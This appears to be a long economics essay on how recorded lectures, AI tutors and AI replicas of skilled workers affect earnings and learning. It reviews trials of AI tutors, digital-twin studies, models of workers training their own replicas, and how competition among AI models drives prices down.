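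The program reached different counties in different years. *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development* (Bianchi, Lu and Song, 2020) uses these differences in timing to compare students who were still young enough for middle school when it arrived with slightly older people who had just missed it. Seven to ten years later, the younger group had 0.85 more years of schooling, scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in math and 0.23 higher in Chinese, and earned 59% more.

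The rise in earnings looks too large to come from the lectures alone. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola put the return to an extra year of school in Mexico at 10% to 19% of hourly wages, so 0.85 more years of school would explain a rise of perhaps 8% to 16%. Better skills may account for some of the rest. The schools also received computers and internet access, although Bianchi and colleagues attributed most of the benefit to the lectures. The published version of the study, *The Effects of Computer-Assisted Learning* (2022), added the finding that the students' mental health declined.

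These programs are not directly comparable to the open courses, because the programs taught children in school while the courses drew volunteers, many of them adults. The comparison still fits the model, in which lectures help most where someone local does the rest of the teaching. Because both governments gave the lessons away, the programs provide no evidence about lecturers' pay.

### South Korea's star lecturers

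South Korea has a large private market in recorded lectures, and its best-known lecturers earn more than most entertainers. Students preparing for the national college entrance exam buy online courses from companies such as Megastudy, Etoos and Digital Daesung. Chae (2023), in *Korea's star lecturers earn more than top athletes*, reported that Lee Ji-young, who teaches social studies, made $10 million a year. The mathematics lecturer Hyun Woo-jin reportedly made 20 to 30 billion won (at least $15 million), more than the footballer Son Heung-min. Choi Tae-seong, a history lecturer who offers his own courses for free, said in November 2026 that a top lecturer needs 10 billion won in yearly sales, according to Lee (2026) on the Korean news site Insight.

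The companies that sell the courses are at least as concentrated as the lecturers. Chae cites a 2020 survey of 1,000 parents in which the three largest companies had 86% of the market for entrance-exam teaching. Korea's public broadcaster, EBS, had 3%, even though its online lectures are free. By May 2026, Megastudy alone had more than 70% of the online market for middle and high school students, according to a Korean stock analysts' report, *A Beneficiary of the Reshaped Education Market* (2026).

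Rosen would say that families pay for courses, even though EBS is free, because the paid courses are better, and they do come with mock exams close to the real one. Adler would say that families pay because the courses are popular, which the mugs and billboards suggest. The exam also gives families a reason to pay, because it ranks students against one another. A course that everyone takes gives nobody an advantage, but a student who drops it may fall behind.

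No single lecturer has the whole market, however. In a 2021 survey reported by Asia Business Daily, 19.1% of students preferred Jung Seung-je for math and 18.9% preferred Hyun. The next two lecturers had 10.8% and 8.9%. The survey measured preferences rather than purchases, and Hyun probably had larger sales. Hyun led among students in the top two grade bands, while Jung led in the third to fifth. A recording has to be pitched at one level, which leaves room for more than one star. An AI tutor that adjusts to each student could remove that room.

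Copying an online lecture costs almost nothing, but prices have not fallen toward zero. Asia Business Daily quoted a stock analyst as saying that students choose a platform largely for its star lecturers, so demand is concentrated at Megastudy and Digital Daesung. Digital Daesung had been raising its fees since 2019. Lecturers can also change companies, and Asia Business Daily's *Willing to Face Lawsuits Worth Hundreds of Millions and Transfer* describes stars who do so at the risk of being sued. Performers do well when several companies want them, as they did in local television in 1949.

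Even Hyun's income of 30 billion won was equal to only about a tenth of one percent of the 26 trillion won Koreans spent on private lessons in 2022, including cram schools and private tutors. Cheap recordings of the best lecturers have not visibly reduced this spending. It reached 29.2 trillion won in 2024 and then dropped 5.7% in 2025, according to another analysts' note, *Private Education Spending Falls* (2026). But the number of students also fell, and average monthly spending among those who took private lessons rose by 2%.

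### Trials of AI tutors

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the evidence on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in their repository, 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. Some of the larger or more relevant trials are below.

| Students | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of math, with pairs of students using Google's Gemini in half the lessons under a teacher's direction, against ordinary lessons | Math scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
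| 165 aged 13–15, United Kingdom | Seven weeks of tutoring by an AI system whose messages a human tutor checked, against human tutors | At least as good, and better on new topics |
| 770 in high school, Taiwan | A five-month programming course with the same AI tutor, with practice tailored to each student or in a fixed order | Tailored practice raised scores on an exam without AI by 0.15 standard deviations |
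| 6,997 in grades 6–8, United States | A math practice platform with and without an AI tutor | Fewer questions completed and no overall gain in later learning |
| About 1,000 in high school, Türkiye | Math practice with an ordinary chatbot or with a version that gave hints | Scores on an exam without AI fell 17% with the ordinary chatbot; the hints reduced the harm |

Two well-known 2025 trials that the review does not cover had favorable results. Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned more, in less time, at home with an AI tutor their own instructors had designed than in a class built around active problem-solving. In Nigeria, a World Bank trial found gains among secondary students who used a chatbot in teacher-guided after-school sessions. The Stanford review draws mainly on preprints and, by its own account, may miss papers published elsewhere.

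In most of the successful trials, teachers or tutors shaped how students used the AI. Teachers in Sierra Leone set the objectives and led class discussions, and British tutors read each message before a student did. The American trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, which came closest to giving students an AI tutor without this kind of guidance, was the largest in the table and found no overall benefit. Its AI tutor helped only on one practiced item, and only when students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Google helped run both the Sierra Leone and British trials, so it was testing its own products.

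The Chinese and Mexican studies show whether gains from recorded lessons last for years, but none of the 52 papers shows this for AI. The American article *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a 2026 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report found that students often do better work with AI, but that the gains frequently vanish or reverse once they lose access to it.

### Why schools kept their teachers

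Free lectures by famous professors have been online for well over a decade, yet schools still put a teacher in front of nearly every class. Lecturing has never been most of a teacher's job, and even in Mexico's television schools the broadcast fills only 15 of every 50 minutes of class.

Much of the rest consists of getting students to do the work. The open courses left that to the learners, most of whom dropped out. Korea's lecturers can rely on the entrance exam to motivate students. An AI tutor can help a little. In another trial in the Stanford review, covering 28,833 students in an online economics course in Türkiye, Ozturk and colleagues sent AI messages with feedback, encouragement and study advice. More students took the final exam, but scores were no better.

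AI has made it harder for teachers to supervise students' work because, unlike a recorded lecture, it can do their homework. Rismanchian and colleagues, also in the Stanford review, studied 3.2 million answers on an American math platform. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on practice problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. On a later supervised test, their odds of answering the pasteable problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the problems with graphs.

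Credentials also give people a reason to enroll. Mexico's television schools award the same certificate as ordinary schools, and students need it to go on to upper secondary school. Free videos and AI tutors award no certificate. As it becomes easier to get a machine to write an essay, a certificate's credibility depends more on somebody having watched the student work.

Classmates matter to some learners as well. EdSurge's *For Best Results, Pair MOOCs With In-Person Support* (2019) quotes a learner named Mazariegos, who valued her online course partly because it made her feel "part of a brotherhood or a sisterhood" of people building businesses. In a small American trial by Gardella and colleagues, 22 programmers worked with either an AI assistant or a human partner. Those with a human partner enjoyed the work more, and their performance declined less when they worked alone a week later.

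An AI tutor has its largest effect on individual help, the task that protects local teachers in the model of Acemoglu, Laibson and List. Suppose that in the earlier example an AI tutor gives every class 50 points of help, as much as the weak teacher can provide in a week. With the online lectures and the AI tutor, her class would learn 50 without her and 71 with her, so she would add 21 points, down from 50. If she also keeps order and makes sure the students do their own work, the school still needs somebody in the room, but that person doesn't need to know the subject as well. In 2001, about 40% of Mexico's monitors had no formal training for the role.

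AI can also narrow the gap between strong and weak teachers by helping the teachers themselves. In an American trial, Wang and colleagues gave 900 tutors real-time suggestions modeled on what an expert would say. The tutors' students became 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and students of the lowest-rated tutors gained most. A trial by Sungu and colleagues in Türkiye found nearly the opposite. They gave 193 teachers a general-purpose AI assistant, which the teachers mostly used to produce class materials that they passed on with little revision. Their students lost motivation and confidence, and exam scores fell among students whose teachers were already below average.

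## How AI copies a person's skill, and how faithful the copies are

The American tutors who improved with AI suggestions were using an expert's way of teaching, which a recording could not have given them. To copy a skill, a developer needs a system that can handle cases the expert never met roughly as the expert would have.

*Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) describes how early automated machine tools recorded a machinist's movements on punched cards or tape and played them back. These tools repeated a job that someone had already done, but AI can draw on thousands of recorded jobs to do a new one.

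### From records to a working copy

Copying a person's skill starts with records of that person at work. Support agents, programmers and lawyers leave such records without trying, in chats, code comments and marked-up drafts, but a nurse who notices that a patient looks wrong usually leaves none.

A developer can use the records in two ways. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on the records. The other is to give the model written instructions and documents to consult, without changing the model itself, which is much cheaper. According to The World of Chinese (2026), Anthropic introduced a standard format for such instructions, called Agent Skills, in late 2025, and Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs adopted it.

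In March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old at an AI laboratory in Shanghai, built colleague.skill, a program for copying coworkers. It imports data from workplace apps such as Feishu and DingTalk, and can then write weekly reports, run workflows and review code, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). Zhou told a Chinese news outlet that he built it in under four hours, the South China Morning Post reported. He meant it for when "your colleague quit, leaving behind a mountain of unmaintained docs". Nearly 15,000 people starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub within days, which shows interest but not that the copies work.

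The developer should then test the copy, either by comparing its answers with the person's actual work or by trying it on a few users first. An instruction file is ready to use the same afternoon, and nothing requires anyone to test it first. Once other people use the copy, the developer can also train it on their corrections.

### Spreading the habits of the best support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the most thorough study of the whole process. It covers 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, and agents spent most of it diagnosing the problem. The best agents asked more questions before offering a solution.

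A supplier of AI software fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past chats labeled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The system suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore its suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

The company ran a pilot with about 50 workers, then gave agents access gradually, mostly between fall 2020 and winter 2021, because only two people ran the training sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the results of the 1,636 agents who got the system with their own earlier results and with those of agents still waiting for it.

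| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | Up 15% |
| Less skilled and less experienced | Up 30% |
| Least skilled fifth | Up 36% |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |

In the first version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. With the AI, the best agents finished their chats a little faster, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

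Several results suggest that the system passed on the best agents' habits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar the strongest and weakest agents' messages were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among agents with AI and didn't rise among the rest. For comparison, an agent's own messages from before and after the system's introduction scored 0.67. When the system crashed, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before using it, so they had learned something.

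The study can't show how much of the improvement came from top performers. GPT-3 already wrote fluent English, which helped agents in the Philippines most, and a link to the right document would have saved time no matter whose work the system had learned from. The system also blended the habits of many agents, favoring the best, so it isn't a digital replica of any one person.

### What the best agents got for it

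The company paid agents by the hour, with bonuses for targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they couldn't tell whether top agents earned anything extra for the chats that trained the system. But bonuses of this kind are based on an agent's own chats, so they don't reward her when other agents improve.

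The system added about 0.3 solved problems an hour for each agent, or roughly 490 an hour across all 1,636. If the best fifth of agents deserved all the credit, each of them accounted for about 1.5 extra solved problems an hour, when the average agent solved two. They surely didn't deserve all of it, but even a third would justify a large raise.

The copying may even have cost top agents money. Managers said that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents hit them. A top agent whose output hadn't changed would then find her bonus harder to earn, partly because the AI had learned from her old chats.

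Top agents followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they stop inventing better answers, the next version will have less to learn from and could eventually be worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no such decline in the months they studied, but they argued that companies may need to pay people for the training material they create. One manager told them that some contact centers already assign their strongest agents to review and rewrite the AI's suggestions.

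A later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found signs that AI can disrupt how top agents work. Both studies are about AI that advises people, so neither shows what happens to the best agents' pay when a company replaces the staff with the copy.

### Replicas of executives and experts

When AI copies a well-known person, the name is much of the appeal, whereas customers of a support line don't know whose habits they are getting. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency company Circle, gave Anthropic's Claude his podcast interviews, public writing and internal company messages to create what he called the "Jeremy Allaire skill". He first used it to draft text, then opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). They can try out ideas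 on it before bringing them to Allaire, who would need more than 250 hours to give each of them 15 minutes.

Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a product management newsletter with over 1.2 million subscribers, sends people who want advice to Lennybot, his AI replica, which has about 100 conversations a day. Alisa Cohn, an executive coach, refers people who can't afford her to her replica. Greg Buzek, who runs a research firm for the retail industry, charges individuals $30 a month to chat with his. Students in an online Harvard Business School course can practice pitching to video avatars of their professors. A marketing executive at the storage company Wasabi used an avatar to address a Tokyo sales team in Japanese.

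Most of these replicas serve people the expert would have turned away, so, like a book, they give the expert a cheap product to sell alongside an expensive one. They also protect the expert's market from other people's AI. BuddyPro, a startup that builds such replicas, advises experts, "If AI replaces expert advice, make sure it's YOUR AI doing the replacing."

Replicas have done worse where people could expect the real person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings. "They actually want to meet me," he said. Adam Dorrell, a software executive, was very impressed by a replica trained on about two million words of his own material, but had a similar experience with it. Students may visit Shipley for an introduction or a reference as much as for an answer, and an employee who consults the Allaire skill still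 needs Allaire to approve the budget.

### How close the copies come

The owner of a replica is a poor judge of it, because he has reasons to like it and seldom asks it anything he doesn't already know. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. The team built an AI copy of one of its members from ten years of personal messages and asked 20 of that person's friends and colleagues to judge it in text chats. The judges picked the copy over a friend imitating the author in seven of ten rounds. When the copy competed with the author, they correctly picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

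A perfect copy would have fooled the judges in about half of those 20 rounds. The judges were right in 13, which could be chance, but judges who are right four times out of five could also get that score. The players talked about set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred personal questions. The game therefore tested whether the copy sounded like the author, not whether it could do the author's job.

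Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier test, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances could tell a person's real replies from the AI's, while strangers did much worse. This difference matters commercially because nearly all of a star's customers are strangers.

AI can copy how a person sounds more easily than it can answer questions as she would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested AI replicas of ordinary Americans. To make each replica, they gave an AI model all of a person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. They then ran 19 new studies, with plans filed in advance, comparing people with their replicas on 164 measures, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

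The study scored accuracy by the distance between a person's answer and their replica's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a replica that answers 6 when its person answers 5 is off by one step out of six and scores 0.83. The study also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had replicas that did too. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers line up perfectly, and 0 means there is no relation.

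| What the AI model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing, the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Age, sex, income and other basic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of personal answers made the replicas barely more accurate than a generic model. The answers did help to rank people, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, and the best setup reached 0.23. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate what a replica can do now.

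Peng and colleagues traced the errors to five distortions. The replicas' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 measures. The replicas relied on stereotypes, so one given a person's full file answered much like one given only age, income and similar facts. They were more accurate for educated, well-off and politically moderate people than for others. Their answers were skewed toward certain opinions, such as trust in other people and acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They were also too rational and too well informed, because the model could not set aside information that the person lacked.

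For a replica that does a job, knowing too much may be an advantage, since nobody wants a copy of an engineer to reproduce her gaps in chemistry. The lack of variety is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to earn a star's income from a replica. Suppose a client values one adviser at $100 an hour, another at $80, and a generic model at $60. If each replica keeps only a quarter of its original's advantage over the generic model, the replicas are worth $70 and $65. The better adviser's lead shrinks from $20 to $5, and in Rosen's model she earns rent only on that lead. The test covered survey answers, so nobody knows whether a quarter is too low or too high for professional work.

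### A few meetings against unlimited copies

Copies could also change how people choose whom to work with. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) compares a hiring manager who meets a few applicants in person with one whose replica interviews the replicas of any number of applicants. The model represents each person as a set of traits, and the best match is the applicant whose traits are closest to what the manager wants. Each replica's traits differ slightly from those of the person it copies.

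Suppose a manager wants someone who scores 0 on a single trait that runs from −1 to 1. The best of three people met in person will be 0.25 away on average, and the best of four will be 0.20 away. Now suppose each replica, including the manager's, misstates its person by about 0.2. With unlimited applicants, the platform can always find a replica that matches the manager's replica exactly. But the person behind it will be about 0.23 away on average, because the match is partly due to errors in the two replicas. Adding more replicas can't reduce that error, so meeting four people in person gives a closer match on average than searching unlimited replicas.

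Liang proved that meeting some finite number of people always beats choosing among replicas on the platform, and that two meetings are enough when people have enough traits that matter. With many traits, nearly everyone is about equally far from the ideal, and one replica appears closest almost entirely because of error. The platform then does about as well as picking one person at random. Meeting two people and choosing the better one is only slightly better, since the second meeting adds little when there are so many traits.

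The result depends on two assumptions. In Liang's model, a manager learns exactly how well a person fits by meeting him, though real interviews are much less reliable. The replicas' error on each trait also stays the same however many traits there are. Where a short test is enough to judge a person, as with typing speed, a search over thousands of replicas should easily do better.

She also found that a platform favors people who have given it more data, even if they are no better suited, because their copies contain less error and a close match is more likely to be real. A famous executive with years of podcasts would have an edge over an equally able one who never gave an interview.

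### Why a worker might refuse to train her replica

As chief executive, Allaire could decide how Circle used his replica. An employee has more reason to worry. Wu and Sundararajan modeled her choice, starting from the fact that a manager sees the result of a job but not how hard the worker tried. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a good result when she makes an effort and uses the replica, and *p*₀ the chance when the replica works alone. If effort costs her *c*, the manager must offer a bonus for good results of at least

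*c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

or she will let the replica do the work and hope. On average the bonus pays her more than the effort costs, and the difference is her rent:

*p*₀*c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Suppose Dana writes market reports. A good report is worth $1,000 to her manager, a bad one is worth nothing, and she has no other job to go to. The first column shows her position without a replica. The second shows training that mainly saves her effort, and the last two show training that mainly improves what the replica can do alone.

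| | No replica | Saves effort | Better alone | Much better alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good report with Dana's effort | 80% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Chance with the replica alone (or no effort) | 30% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Cost of her effort | $100 | $50 | $80 | $80 |
| Bonus the manager must offer | $200 | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| Her average pay | $160 | $90 | $180 | $380 |
| What her effort adds for the manager | $500 | $500 | $400 | $200 |
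| Dana's rent | $60 | $40 | $100 | $0, because she loses the job |

Training the replica to save Dana effort improves the reports and makes her day easier, but it lowers her rent from $60 to $40 because the manager no longer has to pay her so much to try. She would therefore rather not train that replica. Training the replica to work better on its own raises her rent to $100, because a good report is then weaker evidence that she worked and the manager must offer a bigger bonus to keep her trying. But if she trains it too far, as in the last column, her effort adds $200 and would cost $380 in pay, so the manager keeps the replica and dismisses her.

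Higher stakes can change the manager's decision. If a good report were worth $2,000, her effort in the last column would add $400, and the manager would keep her. Wu and Sundararajan therefore expect replicas to displace people first in low-stakes work, such as making pictures for a blog post.

A short-sighted worker trains the replica as far as she can. With her bonus already fixed at $200, Dana could train it fully, make no effort and collect $150 on average, compared with her usual $60. Then the manager dismisses her, and by the third report she has lost more than she gained. In the model, a manager who expects this offers no bonus. The manager may later rehire Dana from time to time to retrain the replica, because it becomes outdated if nobody updates it.

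Dana can keep a skill from being copied only if nobody else's records contain it. If ten people write similar reports, one colleague's cooperation is enough to replace them all. The support agents could not hold back because the company already had their chats, and colleague.skill works from messages that the employer may hold. Whether workers can refuse therefore depends largely on legal rights over those records.

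### When experience counts for less

General AI systems can weaken a skilled worker's position even if nobody copies her. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) use "commoditization" to mean that buyers treat workers as interchangeable. They studied 49,610 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They measured how well a freelancer's profile and hourly rate predicted the number of contracts she won before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

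In the fields most exposed to AI, such as translation, the predictive weight of credentials, client ratings and self-description fell by about 7.8% relative to unexposed fields, while the weight of price rose by about 1.1%. These changes grew over time, reaching 10.1% and 1.8% by the final year, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*. Work also moved toward cheaper freelancers, which suggests that price gained weight because of commoditization rather than because clients took a high rate as a sign of quality.

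Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile as it stood in March 2026, so their data omit freelancers who had closed their accounts. They also couldn't fully separate a change in clients' tastes from a change in the jobs on offer. Employees with long contracts may fare differently from freelancers.

This is nevertheless the reverse of the superstar effect, in which television made small differences between entertainers matter more. AI assistance seems to have made differences between translators matter less, as it did between support agents. The shift is modest so far. By early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, freelancers with strong profiles had lost about a tenth of their hiring advantage.

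## How competition between copies divides the gains

Once the best of the three singers in the earlier example can be copied for almost nothing, her copies can fill every hall. Her earnings then depend on what else the hall owners can buy.

The halls have 111,000 seats in total, and the singers are worth $1.02, $1.01 and $1.00 a seat. When each sang in person, the best could earn up to $1,600 a night. Suppose copies of her cost nothing to make and nobody can copy the other two. The owner of the largest hall could still hire the middle singer in person for $500, which is what she would earn outside music, and clear $100,500. A copy of the best singer would bring in $102,000, so he would pay up to $1,500 for it. By the same reasoning, the owner of the middle hall would pay up to $600 and the owner of the smallest up to $510.

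If copies of the middle singer also cost nothing to make, she will sell them for almost nothing, as in Borghans and Groot's example. The owners will then pay only a cent more per seat for the best singer, or $1,110 across all 111,000 seats.

| | Most the best singer can earn | Most the other two can earn from singing | Left for the halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy anyone | $1,600 | $1,100 | $110,400 |
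| Copies of the best singer only | $2,610 | $0 | $110,610 |
| Copies of the best and the middle singer | $1,110 | $0 | $112,110 |

Copying makes the top performer richer only while the runner-up is hard to copy. Once copies of both are on sale, the top performer can charge the runner-up's marginal cost plus the value the buyer places on the difference in quality. If her copies cost more to run, the extra cost comes out of her margin. Suppose the difference in quality is worth one cent per seat. If her copies cost half a cent more per seat in compute, she would keep half a cent. If they cost two cents more, she would lose the halls to the runner-up.

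In the last row most of the gain goes to the halls, because nobody can copy their seats. If the halls competed for the same listeners, some of the gain would reach the public as cheaper tickets. *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025) models a similar effect across a whole economy. In its model, a scarce input complements labor and capital, and it takes a growing share of national income as it becomes the bottleneck.

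However, the runner-up may not make a copy. If recording a performance costs $600, the best singer can pay that out of $1,110, but the middle singer expects to sell at marginal cost and would never get her $600 back. So the middle singer stays out, and the best singer can charge as if she had no rival. Competition reliably holds prices down only when the runner-up has already paid for the first copy or has another reason to make one.

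### How much of a saving the innovator keeps

In *The Macroeconomics of Superstars*, Korinek and Ng (2017) analyze a similar problem for companies that compete on cost. In their model, traditional firms all use the same methods and sell at cost. An innovator then pays a fixed cost to develop a digital process that does a fraction *g* of the work at a marginal cost close to zero. Their example is an online travel agency, which can displace thousands of travel agents once somebody has programmed the website.

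Say the traditional cost is $100 a unit. The innovator's cost is $100 × (1 − *g*), and it cannot charge more than $100 without losing its customers to the traditional firms. Below that ceiling, the most profitable price depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is greater than 1, the innovator does best to charge its own cost times *e*/(*e* − 1). Before fixed costs, its share of revenue comes to

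the smaller of *g* and 1/*e*

The table works this out for one industry that used to sell 100 units, with *e* = 4.

| Work automated (*g*) | Innovator's unit cost | Price | Units sold | Innovator's profit | Spent on labor and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 100 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 0.2 | $80 | $100 | 100 | $2,000 (20% of revenue) | $8,000 |
| 0.25 | $75 | $100 | 100 | $2,500 (25%) | $7,500 |
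| 0.5 | $50 | $67 | 506 | $8,400 (25%) | $25,300 |

When *g* is 0.2, the innovator would like to charge $107 but has to leave the price at $100. It keeps the whole saving, and the industry spends a fifth less on workers and equipment. When *g* is 0.5, the innovator earns more by cutting the price by a third and selling five times as much. It keeps a quarter of revenue as profit, and the industry spends two and a half times as much on workers and equipment as before.

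These results are sensitive to *e*. If *e* were 2, the innovator that automated half the work would still charge $100 and keep half of all revenue.

Korinek and Ng also considered the case where every industry automates to the same extent. At *g* = 0.2, total output rises by 25% and wages don't change, so innovators get the entire increase. At *g* = 0.5, output doubles and wages rise by half. Workers therefore do worst early on, when the new method is a little cheaper than the old one but not cheap enough for anyone to cut prices.

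A second firm with the same technology can lower the price. Korinek and Ng assumed that each firm decides how much to sell and takes the other's output as given. Two equal firms then act as if demand were twice as elastic, so together they keep 1/(2*e*) of revenue, half of what one firm would keep. At *g* = 0.5, the price falls from $67 to $57, and the two firms share an eighth of revenue instead of a quarter. Customers gain even at *g* = 0.2, where the price drops to $91 with two firms.

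A rival can stay in the market without automating as much as the leader. If the leader has automated half the work, the rival needs to automate only a third, and would drive the leader out if it automated more than 62.5%. These firms do better than the singers, who undercut one another on price.

The fixed cost limits how many rivals a market can support. In the example, one firm alone earns $8,400 before development costs, while two firms earn about $3,350 each. If the technology costs $4,000 to develop, both firms lose money when they share the market. Korinek and Ng's slides, *The Macro-Economics of Superstars* (2017), describe this as a natural monopoly, in which society has to choose between paying a high markup and paying twice for the same invention.

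### Subsidies, public funding and two-part prices

If something costs $50 to supply and sells for $67, a customer who would have paid $55 doesn't buy it. An innovator also collects only part of the benefit its invention creates, so some worthwhile inventions never get made. Korinek and Ng proposed three remedies and saw problems with each.

The government could subsidize the innovator's sales. If it paid a quarter of the price, the innovator would still receive $67, customers would pay $50, and sales would rise from 506 units to 1,600. The subsidy would cost $26,700, and the innovator's profit would rise from $8,400 to the same $26,700. Unless the government could tax the profit back, the largest payments would go to the firm that already had the most money. The taxes that fund the subsidy would also do some economic damage.

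Alternatively, the government could pay for the invention and let every firm use it. Competition would bring the price down to $50 and the innovator's rent would disappear. This also needs a lot of tax money, and it works only if the researchers don't demand star salaries and anyone can use the result, because an invention that only a few experts understand would create a new rent for those experts. In Darden's *The Power of Superstar Firms Amid the Pandemic*, which covers the same research, Korinek recommended public funding over breaking up large companies or taxing their excess profits, since those policies reduce rents but can also reduce innovation.

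With a two-part price, each customer pays a fixed fee and can then buy as many units as she likes for $50. She can buy every unit she values at more than it costs, and the fee pays for the invention. The fee is hard to set because one that a large company would hardly notice could drive a small one away. The seller therefore needs to know how much each customer gains and charge accordingly.

### When lower prices don't bring enough new sales

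All of this assumes that *e* is greater than 1, so that a price cut raises revenue. Some demand responds less to price. For example, a company that has to file its taxes once a year won't file more often because the price has dropped. If *e* is 1 or less, a single innovator never gains from cutting its price, even when its costs are almost zero, so it charges the old price and keeps the whole saving. At *g* = 0.9, that saving is 90% of revenue, whereas an innovator facing an *e* of 4 would keep 25%.

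Korinek and Ng thought this case made competition policy more urgent, and their formula for two firms shows why. With *e* = 1, a second equal firm would limit the two firms' combined share to half of revenue, however much they automated.

Demand for AI may be close to this case in the short run. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. It compares companies that host the same model and change their prices on different days. A host that cut its price by 1% sold just over 1% more. Some of those customers must have come from other hosts, so demand for AI as a whole probably responds less. The estimate is preliminary and covers only short-run changes. Businesses take months to find new uses for a cheaper tool, so demand could be much more elastic over several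 years.

If that is right, buyers can't count on AI companies to lower prices in order to sell more, so low prices depend on several companies competing.

### Prices and market shares since 2023

So far, several companies have sold competing AI models, and prices have dropped very fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents.

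The pace of the decline is consistent with quality-gap pricing. The cost of a new level of performance first falls 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, suggested that companies can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down. But the same pattern could arise with no change in profit margins if engineers find the easiest savings first. Nils Lehr, a reader, suggested in a comment on the article that part of the decline may be a subsidy from investors, because AI companies have been selling at a loss.

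Much of the competition comes from open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with enough chips can run a copy and sell access to it. Korinek and Ng wanted governments to pay for an invention and let everybody use it, and these private companies do roughly that. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies selling access to models by December 2025, up from 27 in late 2024. Fourteen open-weight models each had at least ten sellers.

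Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score on a combined index of tests. Only the developer and its partners can sell a closed model. Weighted by use, open-weight prices changed in about one week in ten, compared with about one week in a hundred for closed models. Developers of closed models tend to improve the product and keep the price steady. Anthropic, for example, charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Buyers of the best models therefore get most of their gain as better work for the same money, and the average price they paid per token hardly changed in 2025.

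Even identical copies don't all sell at the same price. Demirer and colleagues were surprised by how much prices differed among hosts of the same open-weight model, with faster hosts tending to charge more. Marginal cost seems to predict the direction of prices well, but not what a particular customer pays this month.

Market leaders don't last long. Anthropic had about half of all use on OpenRouter in early 2025, Google passed it by the middle of the year with just over 40%, and xAI took a large share from both in late August. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of use, and none existed in February. OpenRouter's customers are mostly startups and app developers, and about half of their use is programming, so large companies may behave differently.

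Data on company spending show a similar contest. Among American companies that pay their bills through the finance firm Ramp, Anthropic had a 41% share in May 2026 and OpenAI 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). By August, OpenAI was gaining again, which Begeek attributed to customers who readily switch models because of performance, prices or data rules. Analysts relied on such figures because neither company disclosed its finances, according to Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026).

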